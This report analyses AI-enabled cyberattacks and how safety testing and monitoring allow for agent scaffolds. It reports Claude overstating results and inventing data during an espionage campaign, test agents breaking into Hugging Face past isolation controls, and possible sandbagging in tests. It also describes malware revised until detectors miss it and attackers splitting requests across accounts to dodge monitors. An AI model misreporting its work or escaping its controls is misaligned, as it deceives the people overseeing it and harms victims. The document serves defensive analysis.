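The most detailed collection of cases is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The three Anthropic researchers analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to show which techniques the user had tried. The sample is not random, and it excludes attackers whom Anthropic never noticed.

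Most of these users wanted help with preparation. Of them, 560, or 67%, used Claude for help with malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, going from one computer to others inside a network they had already entered. Lateral movement usually involves reacting to a live system, so it is one of the better signs in the data of an agent attacking in a continuous loop. The low figure suggests that most recorded misuse did not involve such a loop.

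It doesn't show that most of the users worked without agents, since about 80% of them used Claude Code, which runs its own loop. Many probably had an agent write and test a malicious program, then carried out the attack themselves.

### More accounts with a high risk score

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding three parts: how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm the activity did or could do. Because they added the parts, rather than multiplying as Murray and colleagues did, someone who has built working malware still gets a substantial score even if there is no known victim. The score therefore measures how much concern a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

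The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but they also see a real shift towards work inside networks that attackers have already entered. For example, the use of Claude to identify accounts on a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

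These shifts are small compared with the jump in risk, and the median user tried 16 techniques in both periods. The mismatch may partly arise because the boundary between low and medium risk falls in the middle of the scores, where a modest increase moves many accounts across it. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average rise of about 0.6 standard deviations would raise the share from 33% to 56%. Claude also improved during the year, so the same request may have given an attacker more help, which would be a real increase in risk even if the attackers had not changed.

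The number of techniques a user tried was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score was 0.27, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so it accounts for only about 7% of the variation in the scores. The correlation for the user's technical skill was almost the same, at 0.28. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) also reports that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A long list of techniques once suggested an expert, but a model can now supply much of the knowledge needed.

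How people used the model was more informative. The 54 users who moved through networks with Claude's help had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of this difference may come from how the score is calculated, since it includes how much the model contributed to the harm.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

One account holder in the study, a group that Anthropic considers Chinese and state-sponsored, received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins, or one target in six if a handful means about five.

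Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. It worked on several targets at once, in sessions that spanned several days, and could resume a job after an interruption. At its busiest, it made several requests per second, far more than a person could.

People chose the targets, approved the move from exploring a system to breaking in, authorised the use of stolen passwords and made the final choice of which data to take. In one typical sequence, the agent worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

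Anthropic's estimate of 80–90% is uncertain because the company inferred it from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, and could see only what passed through Claude. If the operators spent days researching targets or checking results with other tools, that work would not appear in Anthropic's records, so the human share may have been larger.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented data. For instance, it claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. An attacker can quickly check a password by trying to log in, but it takes more judgement to tell whether a stolen document is valuable.

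Anthropic, which supplied the model, eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, no supplier would have been watching, and only the targets could have detected the attack.

### Why this campaign scored 100

The group used 30 techniques from the catalogue. The median was 16, but dozens of medium-risk users used about as many as the group, and several low-risk users tried more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the top score mainly to the scaffold the group had built, which let the agent explore a network, break in, move around and collect data as one continuous operation, deciding for itself what to do next. Someone who asks a chatbot for 30 separate pieces of malicious code may use just as many techniques, but still has to carry out the attack.

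This explanation is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it. A state-sponsored group that broke into government agencies would score highly on threat and harm even if a person had typed every command. Guru and colleagues also designed the score after Anthropic had already judged the campaign exceptional. They could not count how many other users had tried the same thing, because the ATT&CK catalogue had no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack. Anthropic and MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, are discussing how to add such behaviour.

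Some outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account when it appeared. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group told Ars Technica in November 2025 that it was hard to believe the attackers were getting so much more out of the models than everyone else. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new.

Beaumont's point is compatible with Anthropic's account that the group relied overwhelmingly on existing, freely available tools. The new element was how little of the work people had to do. Tentler's doubt is harder for outsiders to settle because the report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records.

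### From one group to many

Anthropic's later report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes attacks the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company found the operating model of the 2025 campaign in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Free software now provides much of the scaffold. In most of the operations described, AI carried out or directed the attack, while people set the targets and reviewed the stolen data.

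Anthropic warns that these are the most notable cases it found and "aren't typical misuse." The report therefore shows that many kinds of attacker can work this way, but not that most do.

The hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos, so attackers don't need the strongest model to run much of an operation automatically. Attackers may have avoided Fable and Mythos because those models have stronger safeguards against hacking, so these cases don't show how much a more capable model would help them.

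A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them connected with Ukraine. Its agents worked in a loop, with security products serving as the verifier. The agents monitored whether these products detected the group's malicious software and, if so, revised the software until the products no longer did. An attacker normally loses time and money when detected, but here detection also gave the agents the feedback they needed for the next attempt. Anthropic concludes that, "at least in theory", capable attackers can now get past this kind of detection faster than defenders can update it.

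This report is also easier to check than the one from 2025. It lists technical traces of the Russian group's activity, and Microsoft had published its own account of one of the group's methods in July 2026.

### Attacks that take hours

The clearest change in the later cases is speed. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware attack it investigated for a client. Agents did in less than ten hours what Unit 42 estimates would take human operators around two weeks. They worked in parallel, shared their results and changed their plans as they went, while a person set the objectives and made the important decisions.

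Two weeks of eight-hour working days is 80 hours, so the agents were at least eight times as fast. The difference in labour was probably greater, because Unit 42 compares the attack to the combined effort of several teams. But the two weeks are the investigators' estimate. The evidence that agents did the work comes partly from the attacker, who described the methods during ransom negotiations and may have exaggerated. Unit 42 also found traces that support the claim, including notes that agents had left for one another.

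The attack didn't require an unknown flaw in the company's software or exceptional skill. The attacker also tried to plant hidden access in the files that configure the company's cloud systems, but strict controls on who could change those files prevented it. An agent's speed helps little against such controls because repeated attempts don't weaken them.

Google reported an even shorter attack in the September edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a team of agents. The agents collected thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours and dealt with technical problems without an operator.

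The table adds two cases from Anthropic's 2026 report. Anthropic suspects the attackers in both cases belonged to ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it.

| Attack | Time | What the attackers achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware attack (Unit 42) | Under 10 hours | Control of key systems across a company |
| Credential theft (Google) | Under 6 hours | Thousands of stolen credentials |
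| Cloud takeover (Anthropic) | About 3 hours | Full control, starting from one stolen credential |
| Theft from a software provider (Anthropic) | About 34 hours | Login data for more than 40 organisations |

An attack that takes less than ten hours can start at eight in the evening and end before six in the morning. A company with nobody able to shut out an intruder at night may not learn of the attack until it is over. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told ITPro that criminals will gravitate to attacks "that are faster than we can respond to".

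It is less clear how much of this speed comes from AI. Only one of the four cases, Unit 42's, includes an estimate of how long people would have taken. Ordinary attack software is also much faster than a person at repetitive work such as searching files for passwords. Agents probably save the most time between such steps, where a person would otherwise read the results and decide what to do next.

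Very fast attacks also leave signs. Unit 42 advises defenders to look for bursts of requests, many logins at the same time, and sudden use of AI models by accounts that don't normally use them.

### How autonomous is autonomous?

Google Threat Intelligence Group declared in the November edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) that the era of autonomous attacks had arrived. It placed the threat at "Stage 5" of its scale, at which AI models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved, so its use of "autonomous" doesn't rule out a person in charge. Two months earlier, the group had described the trend as gradual rather than a single dramatic leap, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

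The human role in these cases was small but important. In the 2025 campaign, an operator could approve in a few minutes what an agent had prepared over several hours, so one person could supervise many attacks. If each agent needed a ten-minute review every four hours, one operator could supervise up to 24 agents. The number would be lower if false reports of success often took up the operator's time.

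Some incidents had no human attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They took about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, most of which made no progress, according to Lorica. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use, though it called the impact minimal. Risk estimates that start from the number of criminals, such as Murray and colleagues', leave out such incidents.

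### Gaps in the record

Most of what the public knows about these attacks comes from companies with a stake in how the attacks are seen. Anthropic reports on the misuse of its own models and its success in stopping it. Unit 42 and Google sell defences against AI attacks and promoted them alongside their findings. These interests don't make the reports false, and the companies are often the only ones with the evidence. The Hugging Face intrusion is an exception, because the victim published its own account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) draws on more than 17,000 recorded events.

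Investigators also seldom publish failed attempts. Suppose 200 groups try to run an attack with agents and ten succeed. If investigators write up only the two fastest successes, readers can't tell whether the success rate was 5% or 50%, and they will overestimate the usual speed. The espionage campaign is unusually informative because Anthropic gave the number of targets and the approximate number of successes. Undetected attacks also go unreported, which biases the record in the other direction.

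No incident shows what the same attackers would have achieved with the same model but without the loop. Anthropic found that the September 2025 campaign was larger than an earlier one in which people had directed the AI much more closely. But different attackers ran the two operations, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the loop.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is in the account study, which gives weak evidence that the loop made no difference. Users with only a chat window got about the same risk scores as those who used Claude Code or connected their own software to the model. The evidence is weak because people choose the tool that suits their plans, and because the score doesn't measure whether an attack succeeded. Someone with only a chat window can also run a slow version of the loop by carrying out Claude's suggestions by hand and pasting back the results.

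Laboratory tests on simulated networks can keep the model fixed and change only its budget or scaffold, but they can't show how real criminals behave. AI companies already hold records that could partly show this. For a given model, they could publish how many banned users let an agent act on a live system, how many carried out the steps themselves, and how many in each group are known to have broken in.

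## How can safety tests allow for scaffolds built after a model's release?

Records of that kind would show how people misuse a model after its release, but the developer has to decide whether to release it before those records exist. Its testers can use only the scaffolds and budgets available at the time, while users keep improving the scaffolds and increasing the budgets. If a better scaffold later makes the model dangerous, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model if it runs only on the developer's own servers, but not if the weights have been published.

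Testers try to allow for later scaffolds through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, scaffolds or further training to get a model to perform as well as it can. Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that completes more than half of a set of dangerous tasks, and its testers get a new model to 38%. The model would stay under the limit at 46% if later users could add 8 points, but would reach 64% if they could add 26. Both gains come from an early attempt to measure how much a model can improve after its basic training.

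### METR's measurements of GPT-4

In 2024 METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or answering a research question. In a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded on 5% of them. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded on about 30%, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then added tools to the scaffold, along with a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

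METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it well as an agent. The evidence was weak even then. Each of the two success rates had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain from the scaffold could be anything from about zero to 16 points. METR had also tried only some of the obvious techniques and expected others to add substantially more.

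The result is also out of date. The success rates of METR's agents levelled off within their budget of 500,000 tokens per task. Newer agents keep improving at budgets a hundred times as large, so a better scaffold can make use of far more tokens.

Testers can also accidentally make a model look less capable by choosing a weak scaffold. Auto-GPT and a common version of ReAct both did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

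### Which failures to forgive

METR's guidelines from the same period are meant to let testers estimate what moderate extra effort would achieve without doing all of it. Testers first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks and read every run that fell short.

Testers treat a failure according to how easily someone could fix it. If an agent submits its repair of the date program without running the tests, although it has plenty of tokens left, a reminder in the scaffold would probably solve the problem. The testers fix it and rerun the task, or count the attempt as a success. If the agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea, they count the attempt as a failure. Some fixes help on one task and hurt on another, as when an agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Testers can count these attempts as successes too, or try to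 fix the problems on the practice tasks and accept any failures that remain.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the agent dramatically. METR suggested that a second team later try to beat the score to check this claim. But METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

METR also proposed a safety margin, an allowance on top of the measured ability for improvements the developer or outsiders might add later. The testers have to declare that this margin is large enough. A margin in percentage points is hard to apply across models. In the earlier 20-step task, halving the error rate per step would take a model from 38% to 62%, well over the company's limit in the example, but would take a model at 5% to only 24%. A margin in reliability per step would avoid part of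 this problem, though testers would still have to guess its size.

The margin for a model on the developer's servers only has to cover improvements made before the next test, but if the weights are published, it has to cover every improvement made for as long as people use the model.

### Testing at several budgets

AISI now tests frontier models at several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. At each budget, it reports how difficult a task the model can solve and how consistently it solves tasks. This helps distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that ran out of tokens. It doesn't show how much a better scaffold would add, since that could improve results at every budget.

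Testing with large budgets is expensive. One way AISI is trying to save money is by defining "minimum informative budgets", which involves checking whether a model has stopped solving harder tasks as its budget grows. This works only if the model, not the scaffold, is what limits performance. The right budget also changes between generations of models. Before late 2025, most agents gained little from large budgets in hacking tests, so a minimum set for them would have been too small for the models that followed.

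AISI also hopes to forecast performance at large token budgets from runs with smaller ones, but still lists this as an open question. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, no model completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have recorded no successes. A forecast from those shorter runs would have to use partial progress, such as the number of steps completed, and assume that the later steps were not much harder than the earlier ones.

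A capability curve does help testers anticipate one change after release, the falling price of tokens. If the price drops by three quarters, an attacker can buy four times as many tokens for the same money. An agent that gains 5.4 points with each doubling, as in AISI's illustration from March, would then gain about 11 points with no change to the model or the scaffold. A tester with the whole curve can predict this gain, at least up to the largest budget tested.

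### Can a testing team stand in for attackers?

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, sets out when a test puts an upper limit on what attackers could do. The testing team has to be at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as the attackers it stands in for. A team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists who might try. The team repeats the test as scaffolds improve. It can use any better scaffold that somebody publishes, so it doesn't have to out-invent the world's programmers.

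This is a more practical standard than finding a model's absolute limit, but how hard it is to meet depends on the attackers. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign built its own scaffold, and a state intelligence service may be better staffed than the testing team. The team also has to match the best attacker rather than a typical one. If each of 200 groups has an independent 1% chance of finding a major improvement and keeping it secret, there is an 87% chance that at least one will.

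Scaffolds can also improve between tests. If a developer tests every six months, an improvement that appears at a random moment is in use for three months on average before the next test. The developer can shorten this delay by testing again whenever a notable new scaffold comes out.

Repeated testing protects people only if the developer can act on the results, so the model has to stay on secure servers. Once the weights are public, the testing team would have to stand in for everyone who might ever improve the model, including what Redwood Research calls "the entirety of the ML research community". No team can do that, so the developer has to forecast later improvements instead and again faces the problem of choosing a safety margin.

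Tests may also understate what a model can do. The model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Redwood Research thought that models at the time could not yet do this in a targeted way, but models have improved a great deal since. Underperformance can also be unintentional. Testers sometimes train a model on examples of people doing the task, which can limit an agent whose best method is one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, for example, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

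### Does safe behaviour survive in a scaffold?

Developers also test whether a model behaves safely, usually by asking it single questions without a scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) examined whether those results still hold when the model runs inside a scaffold. Gringras pre-registered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. The study collected 62,808 responses from six models and analysed 60,112, excluding empty responses and some that came from the wrong model or prompt.

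The questions tested for social bias, false beliefs, sycophancy (agreeing with the user to please them), and whether the model refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop. In the second, another copy of the model criticised the initial answer. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, gave each part to a separate copy of the model and combined the results.

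Direct answers were safe 75.9% of the time, compared with 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce's rate was 7.3 points lower than the rate for direct answers. The table shows the change for each model, in percentage points.

| Model | Safe when asked directly | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
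| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's figures leave out the sycophancy questions, so they are not directly comparable with the rest. The averages hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't assume that a scaffold that was safe with one model will be safe with another.

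The loss of 7.3 points may reflect the test more than the models. Most of the questions were multiple choice, and map-reduce usually passed on the parts without the answer options. Gringras found that switching between multiple-choice and open questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points even without map-reduce. In a smaller experiment, where every copy saw the whole question, combining several answers made almost no difference. Still, a scaffold that can lose the answer options can presumably lose a safety instruction too, and that would be a real harm rather than an effect of the test format.

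The small changes with ReAct are only weakly reassuring about long-running agents. In the runs where each round was recorded, the model used a tool only about a quarter of the time. Its tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, so nothing it did could affect the outside world. When Srinivasan and colleagues asked agents to write a program, the gap in safety between teams and single agents was much larger.

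### What the companies' rules require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers should use the best scaffolds available, the model's most capable settings and a version that almost never refuses. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further, as an attacker could. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and promises to follow new techniques and reassess its tests as needed. It must also look again if a change in how it offers a model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, means its earlier reports no longer apply.

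These rules recognise the problem but set no token budget, number of attempts or fixed interval between tests, leaving those choices to OpenAI. OpenAI also decides whether a better scaffold built by outsiders matters enough to test again. The details may soon change. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the "critical" threshold for hacking. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, and the definition explicitly includes the model's tools.

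OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of its safety rules under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It repeats the point about lower bounds and adds safety margins, but doesn't give their size. For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is more cautious than waiting for proof, but how cautious depends on how much evidence OpenAI needs to rule out a crossing.

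The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no rule on which scaffolds or how much test-time compute testers should use. Earlier versions called for using 1% of compute on elicitation and a sixfold buffer below the danger threshold. In 2024 Anthropic replaced both with a general requirement to match the effort expected of potential attackers, because specific methods could become outdated. It also allowed six months' worth of later improvements, rather than three, to build up before a full reassessment, to give its teams time for more thorough tests.

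Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes a risk report every three to six months. A significantly more capable model can trigger an extra analysis in between. The policy has no such trigger for a better scaffold around an existing model, so the public might wait up to six months for an assessment of the new scaffold.

Anthropic had a point about specific rules, since the 500,000 tokens that METR considered generous in 2024 would be far too few today. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has matched "expected" attackers. If companies published the scaffold, the budget and the whole capability curve with each result, outsiders could judge this without a rule fixing a number that soon becomes too low. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that government agencies use their buying power to require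 recurring tests and audit logs from suppliers, and a new assessment after any material change in a model's performance.

### Limits on the whole system

Since no test can cover every future scaffold, developers also restrict what agents can do and monitor them in use. The agent that repairs the date program has to edit a file and run some tests, but it doesn't need passwords or internet access. Without these, a smarter agent or a larger budget adds little danger as long as the restrictions work, but they sometimes fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the agents that broke into Hugging Face got past controls intended to isolate them.

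These restrictions also don't stop an attacker who builds a scaffold for the agent and approves all of its permission requests. A company that hosts the model could still limit how much each customer spends. Suppose an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 5% of the time. A limit of $100 a day allows ten attempts, which gives a 40% chance of at least one success on the first day and 92% after five days. The limit mostly gives somebody more time to notice the attack, and an attacker with five accounts could make the same fifty attempts in one day. It would also block large legitimate projects such as Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Hosts could raise the limit for customers they have checked. OpenAI lists a similar measure, restricting access to trusted users, among its possible safeguards.

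Monitoring works better when it covers a whole campaign instead of single requests. Suppose a monitor flags 1% of ordinary requests and 3% of an attacker's, because most steps of an attack look like normal computer work. A single flag is weak evidence of an attack, but over 1,000 requests an ordinary customer collects about 10 flags, give or take 3, and the attacker about 30. If the attacker spreads the same requests over 50 accounts, more than half of those accounts will have no flags. The host then has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker, which is harder if the attacker also uses other companies' models. Some honest customers, such as security testers, would also collect many flags, so a person still has to review each case before cutting off access.

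OpenAI now monitors all uses of Astra as an agent, including in its own training and tests. The monitors read the model's written reasoning and can trigger a security response to interrupt risky activity. According to Constantin, the monitoring takes about 20% more computation.

The developer of an open-weight model can't limit spending or monitor use. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting companies, businesses that build on the models, and users to each secure the systems they control. Hosting companies could then limit spending and monitor use of open-weight models, but an attacker could avoid these controls by running the model on private computers.
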